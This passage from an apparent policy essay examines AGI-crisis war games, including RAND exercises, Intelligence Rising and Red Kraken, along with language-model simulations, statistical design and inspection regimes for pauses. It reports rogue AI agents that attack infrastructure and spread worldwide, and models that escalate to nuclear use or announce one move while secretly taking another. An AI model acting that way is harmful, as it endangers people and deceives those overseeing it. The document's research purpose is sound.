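The response to a Chinese attack has a preemptive motive, because the players feared that the cyberattack might be only the start. It also rules out the other responses, since a president could hardly mobilise forces against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation against a rogue AI. If the players had persuaded the president to mobilise in the first turn, they would have learned a week later that they had threatened the country whose help they most needed.

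They therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when such measures are the best choice. Suppose mobilising is worth 5 if China is responsible and −10 if a rogue AI is. Asking China for help is worth −5 in the first case and 8 in the second. Strengthening defences is worth 3 in both. A leader should then strengthen defences if she puts the chance that China is responsible between 38% and 87%, ask China for help if she puts it lower, and mobilise if she puts it higher.

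A year after these exercises, part of the scenario happened on a much smaller scale in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, even with its own records. After one week, the players had a firm answer about agents that had spread worldwide. A real government might have to wait longer, under pressure to respond the whole time.

The players knew the government could not produce such an answer by itself. Most people able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system work for private companies, and the owners of the affected networks hold much of the evidence. Many thought existing tools would be inadequate against an attack on this scale, and that an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue AI was behind it. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before any such attack.

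### Other RAND scenarios and the view from Europe

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists played Viral Uplift, a scenario about biological weapons. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and when a threat would justify escalation. Most of this concerns terrorism and public health as much as great-power rivalry, and the players' highest priority was better surveillance for outbreaks. But the question of escalation is relevant to an intelligence explosion, because the players had no agreed threshold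 even for AI-designed viruses, and governments have been thinking about biological weapons for far longer than about automated AI research.

Two more RAND designs deal directly with an AI-armed rival. In Cyber Surprise, China leads in AI for cyber operations, so the players respond to an existing capability instead of a forecast. Breakwater is a two-player game about preventive attack. Each player faces an opponent and has to worry about what the other side fears, whereas a committee made up entirely of American advisers can only discuss those fears.

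Few discussions of a US–China crisis include European governments, though either side might need their help. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet ministers.

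In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor's model with the same abilities and few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download. The ministers could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer helps much once criminals can run an equivalent model on their own machines.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer meant damaging a company the government considered a strategic asset and admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

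An American president could have the same difficulty restraining a leading AI company during a race with China. The exercises also suggest that consulting allies could be slow. Players found international negotiations too slow once the crisis began, and disagreed about whether to share information only with trusted partners or also with possible adversaries. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds and ways of cooperating beforehand.

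None of the European sessions involved a rival's AGI project, so they are evidence about how governments handle an AI emergency, not about preventive attack. But as in RAND's American exercises, players wanted to understand the technology for themselves, were reluctant to depend on companies, and wished that someone had written the plans earlier.

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players run competing governments and companies, and each player's actions affect the others. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. The game grew out of role-playing exercises at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. It is meant to explore how AI might develop and to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from it.

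Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in the journal version of their paper. In the standard design, two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its AI research effort among the possible projects. A "technology tree" determines which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which affect whether its actions succeed.

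All the teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results together. A team that suspects an attack therefore has to decide whether to act without seeing the other side's move, much as in Schelling's story of the burglar. The limit of two policy actions also restricts how many issues a government can address. If it uses one on Taiwan and the other on an election, it has none left for negotiating about AI safety.

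TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and the United States and China, both nuclear powers, were soon close to a confrontation. The escalation came partly from the players and partly from the moderator, who decides how the simulated world reacts.

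#### When a bloc fell behind

All the teams in the game are trying to reach what the facilitators call "radically transformative AI". The facilitators found that companies generally joined their home governments, forming an American bloc and a Chinese one. In races between the blocs, the losing side often took military action to stop the winner from deploying the technology, which is the preventive attack that the bargaining model describes.

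Over the years, the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Burdette and Demelash were more reassuring, because few situations met all their conditions for an attack. A player may accept those conditions more readily than a head of government would, because losing a simulated war does the player no harm, and a player who knows the game is almost over has little to gain from patience.

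The facilitators also saw that teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, which left power divided among several of them, with no single winner for the others to stop. A bloc that attacks because it expects to lose the race may therefore be wrong about how far behind it is, especially when teams can make some moves in secret.

Taiwan came up often in the exercises but did not usually decide the outcome. When teams used force before the final stage, they mostly did so over Taiwan. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. A real disruption would probably also only slow progress, since chips already in data centres would keep running.

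#### Theft, racing and broken agreements

Players used cyber operations widely, especially for espionage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all their games. The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading closed model by a foreign state, so real states may be more cautious than the players, or better at hiding their thefts.

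The companies also raced one another. They often told governments that safety mattered to them but gave it low priority internally. American companies and their government disagreed about using AI in autonomous weapons, but usually settled by trading policy concessions or resources. The real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in a similar way and ended up in two courts, so the game may make such conflicts look easier to resolve than they are.

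Governments were slow and mostly reacted to events. American elections interrupted long-term plans, while the China teams were generally more consistent in trying to reduce risks. This difference may reflect players' assumptions about China more than how China would actually behave. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties, so they are unlikely to portray the Chinese leadership reliably.

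Agreements were possible but difficult. Companies usually cooperated only when governments made them, through nationalisation in China or public-private partnerships in the United States. Even after the teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Yet outcomes that the facilitators considered good almost always required rivals to coordinate.

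The facilitators came to think that a successful agreement often has to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also became more willing to accept that China might "win" the race if such an agreement protected Western states. A guarantee of autonomy would remove the declining side's main reason to attack, but the winner could break it later, which is the commitment problem. Players who had just watched other teams cheat on smaller agreements had good reason to doubt such a guarantee.

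#### How much the findings depend on the facilitators

An outside specialist interviewed the three senior facilitators about the games and grouped their answers into recurring patterns. The facilitators ran the games, so they are well placed to notice patterns, but people remember dramatic events better than dull ones, so wars may be overrepresented in their answers. They also refereed the moves, so their own views about AI had already influenced the results they were recalling.

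Individual players matter too. One small session had five players, two of them playing the United States. A single player with previous experience ran China and committed large resources to secret moves early in the game. If China did well, it would be hard to know whether its strategy or the player's experience was responsible.

### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. Published accounts of how its games went are mostly anecdotes, which suggest possible outcomes but cannot show how common they are.

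In one such game, a developer withheld from the public an AI that used nearly half of the world's computing power and was far ahead of all others. In another phase, the public had access to frontier models, but this did not change the outcome much. One person involved thought China could have been bolder. A cautious China player might never attempt sabotage or theft, which would make the game look much more stable than it would with a reckless player.

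The story in *AI 2027*, in which a model is stolen and military forces move around Taiwan, resembles what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising often saw. Different people designed the two exercises, so the resemblance is some reason to take the pattern seriously. It is not strong confirmation, because both groups created their games out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI, and people who share that concern are more likely to want to play.

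### Who plays China

These exercises provide little direct evidence about how China would react, which is one of the most important unknowns in a US–China crisis. RAND invited American officials and Western analysts to give advice in Washington, so China's decisions were scripted. In Intelligence Rising, whoever is taking part plays the Chinese roles.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used an AI agent instead of human players for the Chinese side in its game *Red Kraken*. A bipartisan group of Americans played the United States. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game begins in the summer of 2027, as China's largest exercise yet around Taiwan effectively cuts the island off. American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks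 that the United States would need to mobilise. Each side then divides a limited number of tokens among ten kinds of target, including ports, freight railways and airports.

Red Kraken is about a war over Taiwan, not a race to AGI. Its method could work for an AGI crisis, but while an agent can learn from China's long record of cyber operations, China has never had to respond to an intelligence explosion. The agent, like a human player, would have to extrapolate from what China has done in other disputes to a situation that its leaders may never have considered.

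Chinese players would help, especially people who have advised Beijing on technology or security. Serving officials might stick to public positions in front of foreigners, but a retired official could tell American players when they were wrongly attributing a fear or ambition to China's leaders. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing thinks AGI will be decisive, so such a correction could change the course of a game.

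### How often players chose force, sabotage, a race or an agreement

The published findings mostly describe choices in words such as "often" and "generally", so readers cannot calculate how frequently players attacked. The table compares what the organisers report.

| Exercise | Force | Sabotage or theft | Racing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | No figure in the summary | No figure in the summary | Players often proposed ways to speed up American AI | Favoured by players who worried most about AI itself |
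| Robot Insurgency | An assertive response if China was responsible | Not the subject | Not the subject | Favoured if a rogue AI was responsible |
| Intelligence Rising | Often used by the bloc that was losing a race | Widespread, especially theft | Generally developed between companies | Difficult, usually imposed by governments |
| AI Futures Project | Mostly anecdotes | Mostly anecdotes | Mostly anecdotes | Mostly anecdotes |

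The rows are not directly comparable. Players in Robot Insurgency favoured confrontation or cooperation only if they knew who was responsible, and they did not know this in the first turn. "Often" in the Intelligence Rising row refers to games in which the blocs were racing and one was losing, so it does not mean that most of the 43 games ended in war.

The exercises also stop at different points. RAND's players meet for two hours and give advice twice. In Intelligence Rising, the losing side tends to use force near the end, when its rival is about to deploy the technology. A Two Moonshots group that recommended restraint might have changed its mind in a third or fourth turn. The difference in length, along with the different players and rules, could explain part of why force is much more prominent in the Intelligence Rising facilitators' account than in RAND's summary.

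In both exercises, players who expected a decisive loss were more willing to take dangerous measures. They did so in Two Moonshots because they believed in a first-mover advantage, and in Intelligence Rising because they could see the rival pulling ahead. This agrees with the bargaining model, although the facilitators and many of the players may have already known the theory.

RAND could probably produce better numbers. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at hundreds of simulations. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift together cover 20 runs. Girven describes the aim as preparing for a crisis, not predicting one, so the reports concentrate on missing plans and capabilities instead of counting votes.

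Six runs of a scenario are too few to give a reliable rate. If none of the six Two Moonshots groups had recommended force, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If nobody had used force in 43 games, the limit would be about 7%. Smith and colleagues write that RAND intends to look for trends once it has run individual scenarios often enough. This analysis would be most useful if each player wrote down, before the discussion, what they would advise and how likely they thought the rival was to gain a lasting advantage. RAND could then measure how strongly that belief affects the choice between force and restraint, and how many players change their minds after hearing the others.

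## What war games can and cannot predict

Organisers can use a game to train officials, look for unnoticed problems, generate hypotheses, or estimate how real governments would behave. The first three uses can work even if the game is unrealistic or played only once. An official can learn whom to call when an AI laboratory reports a break-in, even if the scenario is far-fetched. A single group can discover that there is no plan for isolating a compromised data centre. One odd game can suggest a hypothesis, provided that somebody tests it afterwards.

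Estimating behaviour, such as how often a government would attack a rival close to AGI, is much harder. Organisers need many runs, players who choose as leaders would, and a simulation in which technology works as it would in reality. A mistake in any of these changes the estimate.

Predd and colleagues mostly use RAND's AGI exercises to look for problems, while Intelligence Rising is partly meant to teach players about catastrophic risks. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that designers who want to make players more worried about escalation may make different choices from those who want to measure it. The frequent wars in Intelligence Rising could therefore help teach players about those risks while making the game a poor forecast.

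Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) make the strongest case for games as research in *Wargaming for International Relations research*. They define a war game by its human players, immersive scenario, rules, and consequences for players' actions. They argue that players behave more as they would in real life than survey respondents do, and that games are useful for studying events too rare to observe. But they advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott thinks this is too modest, because a researcher who learns what causes a behaviour should also be better at predicting when it will happen.

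A war game whose players are too aggressive might still predict how much a change in circumstances affects decisions. In an invented example, 60% of groups recommend force when they expect the rival's lead to last, and 40% do when they expect it to be brief. Real leaders would choose force 40% and 20% of the time. The game overestimates both rates, but its 20-percentage-point difference between them is correct. That difference is accurate only if players exaggerate by the same number of percentage points in both versions.

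### How little six runs can show

Even if RAND published how many of its six Two Moonshots groups favoured force, six groups would be too few to estimate reliably how often similar groups would do so. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with it.

| Share of groups recommending force | Range after 6 runs | Range after 48 runs |
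|---|---|---|
| One in six | 0.4–64% | 7–30% |
| One in three | 4–78% | 20–48% |
| Half | 12–88% | 35–65% |

If three of the six groups had recommended force, the result would be consistent with such groups doing so rarely or nearly always. Having a dozen people in each group adds less information than it seems to, because they hear the same arguments and produce one recommendation, so one persuasive player can sway the whole group.

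A well-funded project can realistically run a war game 48 times. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a Taiwan Strait crisis in 48 teams. Even with that many runs, if half the teams made a given choice, the range of uncertainty around that result would span 30 percentage points. The range covers only chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if every team had played under a misleading rule.

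### Players, stakes and referees

Few war game players have ever had to decide whether to go to war. Lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament, list the difference between elite and other players as one of the open questions about war games. Former officials know how a government works, but a president also has to think about voters, allies and her own place in history.

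War games also cannot reproduce the stakes of a real crisis. Tecott calls it a leap to assume that players behave as policymakers would if cities and millions of lives were at risk. A game could therefore overstate or understate the risk of an attack. Players may attack out of curiosity because nobody will die, but they may also wait when a frightened leader might attack.

Americans who play Chinese officials may also attribute American fears to them, so a simulated Chinese attack may reflect only an American player's belief that AGI will be decisive.

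Referees have even more influence on the result. Tecott warns that referees are often short of time, work out of sight and sometimes push a game in the direction they want. In May 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack on Midway as a game. Two of them later recounted that the dice gave American bombers nine hits, enough to sink two Japanese carriers, but the senior umpire reduced the hits to three and returned one of the carriers to play. Japan lost all four carriers of its striking force in the real battle a month later.

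A referee in an AGI game has less to go on than the umpires of the Midway war game, who knew roughly what a bomber could do. The referee has to decide how long sabotage would delay a rival, or whether a new model can find submarines. In the earlier bargaining example, the length of the delay determined whether a strike was worthwhile, so a referee who announces a long delay does much to make force look sensible.

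Finally, the scenarios assume that AGI is near, or at least that the question is urgent. Players who join an exercise called "Day After AGI" have good reason to expect the AI to matter. In a real crisis, some advisers would dismiss the warning as hype, and the government might never hold the meeting that the game simulates. A high rate of attack in a game is therefore conditional on such a crisis occurring. If there were a 10% chance of a crisis in the next decade and 40% of crises led to an attack, the chance of an attack would be about 4%.

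### Games checked against events

The SIGMA games on Vietnam are the most striking example of war games that proved right. The Pentagon ran them from 1962 to 1967, and players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games repeatedly predicted that bombing would not defeat the communists and that the war would be long and hard to limit. The result held when the scenario, rules and players changed. An account from the Hoover Institution, which holds the records, adds that the games predicted great unrest at home and a need for up to 500,000 American troops.

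The Americans who played the communists also seem to have understood them. In 1962, they explained that they were playing to win even if it took years, while the American side seemed to be playing not to lose. So people can sometimes play a foreign enemy well. But these players could study the Vietnamese communists' eight-year war against France, and players simulating an AGI crisis would have no comparable record.

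SIGMA is weaker evidence that games can predict what a government will *choose*. In all of the games, the American side tried to bomb North Vietnam into submission, as the United States later did. But according to the archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the April 1964 game was designed to test strategies the government had already proposed. Players chose bombing partly because it was already the plan. Players in later games could also draw on real events. The game in the agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* took place in the last week of July 1965, just as President Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 to 125,000 troops.

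The games changed some minds. John McCone, the CIA's director, and George Ball, a senior diplomat, both recorded that they had lost confidence in bombing. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. His complaint was reasonable in principle, since the referees had to decide how much bombing North Vietnam could bear, and nobody could prove at the time that they had judged it correctly. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the games put human emotion ahead of rational calculation of damage, and Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past him to the president.

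Schneider warns against calling a game good because its forecast came true. People remember SIGMA for its accuracy and have forgotten many games that were wrong, so SIGMA's success can't show how often games are right. She values game records more for what they show about the players' reasoning and beliefs.

Games are arguably better at finding gaps in preparation than at predicting events. In 2019, the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. Agencies were unsure who was in charge, and protective equipment ran short. Both problems appeared in the Covid-19 pandemic the following year. The organisers could find these problems without knowing when a pandemic would come or which virus would cause it. RAND's findings about missing plans and too little technical expertise could be useful in the same way, even if no crisis resembles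 its scenarios.

### Language models as players

Games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using large language models as the players. By Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' definition, the resulting exercises are simulations rather than war games because they have no human players.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models of the time in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some form, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear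 weapons. The researchers cautioned that their instructions had probably influenced the results.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partially repeated the experiment with one small model and the neutral scenario, running each variation ten times. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Instead adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation reduced the score by 57%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that officials can use such models more safely than critics fear. But if such a short addition can more than halve escalation, the original score is weak evidence of how a government would act.

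#### Comparing models with experts

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a war game. In the game, the experts advised the American president after Chinese militia boats confronted an aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and again after a new AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members. The researchers gave the same game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ran 80 simulated games for each configuration.

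The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts'. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. But this count gives ordering a cyber operation the same weight as starting a war, so it can hide a dangerous difference. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels.

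The models were also poor at simulating disagreement. When Lamparth and colleagues had them write out a discussion among six advisers, the advisers made short statements and rarely argued, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference. Newer models may play roles better, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a model told to play the Chinese leadership would answer as that leadership would.

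#### Payne's nuclear crises

Newer models have produced more alarming results. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

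At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The one exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a rule for random accidents turned a lesser attack into a full one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

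Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This looks relevant to a government that thinks it has only weeks to stop a rival. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the two effects.

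The game's rules probably explain much of the violence. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Although nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, a model playing to win had little reason to make concessions. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in training to avoid giving in, or may have treated concessions as a threat to their reputations. The scoring system is a simpler explanation, and a version of the game that rewarded peaceful settlements would test it.

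Payne also reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted. This is weaker support for the theory of preventive war than it sounds, because the scenario included a warning to the rising side that its opportunity might not come again, and the theory was probably in the models' training data.

#### Why this says little about governments

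A model learns from writing about war, including theory, history and fiction, which gives more space to crises that escalate than to those that end quietly. It also has no cities to lose and no generals who might object. American players in Cold War games were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, according to Reid Pauly's 2018 study of the records, but Payne's models used them in nearly every game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic simulations are still scarce, so nobody knows how to correct for such differences.

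Running more games gives a more precise estimate of how often a model attacks, but not of how often governments would. If a model attacks in half of 1,000 games, the 95% confidence interval for its attack rate is about 47% to 53%. That rate applies to one model with one set of rules and instructions, and the rate for governments could be 5%. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis, or running it again unchanged, can change what models decide. Models may also respond differently because someone is testing them, which is the subject of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

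Simulations are more useful as evidence about the models themselves. Officials may ask a model for advice during a crisis, so they should know whether a deadline makes it more aggressive. Designers of human war games can also test a scenario cheaply on models first. If a small change of wording makes most simulated games end in war instead of peace, they can rewrite the scenario before inviting fifty experts.

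### Better designs

The best way to learn what pushes players towards force is to run the same game many times and change one thing. Lamparth and colleagues did this with their human teams, randomly varying how accurate the AI weapon was, how well its crew had trained, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. Only China's attitude had a detectable effect on what the experts recommended. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) likewise treats a crisis game as an experiment.

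An AGI game could vary whether the rival's lead is likely to last, how reliable the intelligence reports are, or whether the rival has offered inspections. Some versions should contain a false alarm, or an AGI that turns out to have little military value, so that players can't assume the threat is real. Before the first run, referees should write down how long they assume each kind of sabotage delays a project, and then test other values.

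Smaller effects take more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for force from 20% to 70% of groups, organisers would need about 15 groups for each version of a scenario, compared with about 93 for a rise from 30% to 50%. If RAND had split the 52 runs that Girven counted between two versions of a single scenario, it could have detected a rise from 30% to about 68%, but would probably have missed a smaller one.

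Written advice from each player before the discussion would be easier to collect, especially if organisers randomly gave players in the same room different versions of the briefing. About 186 players, or 15 sessions of 13 people, would then be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. This method would measure individual advice, not the group's decision.

Researchers who run war games should also preregister the study, which means publishing the main question, the number of runs and the method of analysis before they begin. Someone who checks 12 unrelated patterns, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 46% chance of finding at least one that isn't real. Preregistration also makes it harder to report only the dramatic games.

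Recruiting players from both countries would help with the problem of who plays China. Organisers could run the same scenario twice, once with former Chinese officials as the Chinese government and once with Americans in those roles. Any difference in the two groups' choices would be a rough measure of how far American players misread Beijing. Chinese players could also take the American side, which might show what they expect Washington to do.

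Nobody can check these games against a real AGI crisis, but organisers could test how well their players forecast smaller events. Before the next AI incident or dispute over a copied model, players could write down how likely each government is to retaliate, impose sanctions or negotiate. Poor forecasts would be a reason to put less trust in the same players' guesses about a war over AGI.

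## Pauses, inspections and reassurance during a crisis

Players in the Two Moonshots exercise who feared AI itself wanted an understanding with China. In a real crisis, the simplest one would be an emergency pause, in which both countries stop the most worrying research for a few months while they negotiate. No governments have tried this with AI, but older arms control suggests what it would involve.

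### An emergency pause, step by step

The two governments would first have to agree on what to pause. Large training runs are the obvious candidate because they occupy thousands of chips for months. But a company could still improve an existing model, and its AI systems could still write research code and run small experiments. If the governments fear an intelligence explosion, the pause also has to cover automated research, which is harder to define because the same model may be doing research for one employee and fixing billing software for another.

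How a pause is defined also affects who gains from it. If Chinese companies are seven months behind, a 12-week ban on large training runs would leave the gap unchanged. A 12-week ban on going beyond today's best model would stop the American companies but let the Chinese ones narrow the gap to about four months. Washington would prefer the first rule and Beijing the second.

Each government would then declare its large data centres, how many chips they hold and what the chips are doing. It would rely on its companies to supply much of this information and to keep to the pause. Inspectors could visit a random selection of the declared sites. Suppose a country declares 40 data centres and secretly continues the banned work at four of them. Inspectors who visit ten have a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four, and those who visit 20 have a 95% chance. They would still have to recognise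 the work when they saw it, and their visits would not reveal undeclared sites.

A complete shutdown is the easiest thing to check, since chips can't be used for research without power. But it would cut off every business and hospital that uses the data centre. If the chips keep serving customers, inspectors have to tell permitted work from banned work. Large training runs need chips to exchange huge amounts of data with one another, so inspectors could look for that traffic or limit the connections. Automated research is harder to spot because much of it involves running a finished model, which is also what customers do.

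Minor cheating during a pause might not matter much. Under Chan and colleagues' growth formula, a rival that secretly kept a tenth of its research computing power would advance at 4% of its former speed, gaining about three days' progress in 12 weeks. With λ at 0.7 instead of 1.40, it would gain about 17 days' progress. The formula does not account for the possibility of a small team making a lucky discovery.

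Inspectors would not need to see model weights, training data or code, and companies would resist disclosing them. Dean guesses that a month's most valuable secrets might fit into ten kilobytes, in which case an inspector could memorize some of them.

The two sides also need to agree on how the pause ends. If it had a fixed expiry date, both would spend the last weeks preparing to restart and suspecting the other of having started early, but companies would be reluctant to stop without one. A short pause that renews unless someone objects, with two weeks' notice before anyone restarts, would reduce both problems. If both countries kept installing chips during the pause, research would resume at a faster pace than before.

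### What fits into four weeks

In the earlier example of a 12-week crisis, the leader had four weeks left when she received the warning. Negotiating a pause with allied support took seven weeks, or perhaps three if diplomats had already drafted the terms, and inspections took additional time. The table gives rough judgements of how long each part would take.

| Measure | Starting from nothing | With preparation |
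|---|---|---|
| Stop known training runs | Days, if companies comply | Days |
| Declare large data centres | Weeks to months | Days |
| Send inspectors | Months to years | Two to three weeks |
| Read power and network meters | Months | Days, if already installed |
| Monitor chips through their own hardware | Years | Days, if already installed |
| Open a line between governments | About ten weeks | Hours |

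The figure for a line between governments comes from the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to in a document signed on 20 June 1963 and opened on 30 August. The figure for inspectors comes from Iraq, where they began work 19 days after the Security Council's resolution of November 2002. The United Nations had created their organisation almost three years earlier and used the time to recruit and train them.

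Without preparation, a government could stop its companies' known training runs within four weeks and perhaps produce a hurried list of data centres, but its rival would have little way to verify either the halt or the list. Governments therefore have to train inspectors, install meters and agree on a format for declarations before a crisis, when these measures seem less necessary.

Rivals can sometimes improvise a way to verify an agreement during a crisis. In October 1962, Khrushchev agreed to let the United Nations verify that his missiles had left Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft could photograph them. This worked because the Americans knew roughly how many missiles to expect and could count them. Watching an AI company delete a model would be less reassuring, because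 the company could keep a copy on a disk.

### Urgent inspections in North Korea and Iraq

In 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites that probably held waste from the separation. American satellite photographs had helped identify them. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On 12 March, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

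By June 1994, the Pentagon was preparing options for bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang helped restart negotiations, and in October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the North's plutonium programme. The deal came 20 months after Blix requested a special inspection. It postponed that inspection, which never took place.

The inspection request did expose a false declaration. It also turned a discrepancy in laboratory samples into a confrontation, because a government asked to accept an inspection must either refuse and look guilty or agree and perhaps reveal what it hid. The freeze was easier to check. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon until the end of 2002 and could see that the reactor was not running, although they never established how much plutonium North Korea had already made. Inspectors in an AI pause would probably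 also find it easier to confirm that a data centre was idle than to find out what its models had learned to do before the pause.

Iraq admitted inspectors, but this did not prevent war. United Nations inspectors under Hans Blix carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003. On 7 March, a separate IAEA team reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and Blix said the remaining work would take months. The United States invaded less than two weeks later.

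American officials treated gaps in Iraq's cooperation as evidence of hidden weapons, so inspections that found nothing did little to reassure them. The bargaining example shows how reliable inspectors have to be. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that her rival has a secret project, and she will attack if her estimate is above 37%. If inspectors find nothing, her estimate will fall below that level as long as they would have detected a real project at least 61% of the time. If she starts at 90%, they would need to detect one more than 93% of the time. A leader who is nearly convinced may not believe that any inspection is that reliable, and she may already have moved forces that she can't keep in place for long.

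Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing before the first inspection what result would be satisfactory. Otherwise, the side that wants to attack can keep asking to inspect more sites.

### Whether AI can be inspected at all

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps et al. that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument builds on their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, which compares technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors can detect cheating if the uses are easy to tell apart, but they will see more unrelated secrets while looking for it if the technology is deeply embedded.

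Nuclear technology is fairly well suited to inspection because its facilities are visible and make up a small part of the economy. AI is poorly suited to it because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, and both are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspection thorough enough to catch a violation would therefore expose military and commercial secrets, and limiting the inspection to protect them would let violations go undetected.

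Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI recognisable. A cartel of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Incentives for companies to join would include higher prices from governments, access to lucrative markets and state help with compliance costs.

That might calm some military fears, but it would do little in this crisis because the project that alarms a rival may be a commercial laboratory's own research, with no military label to check.

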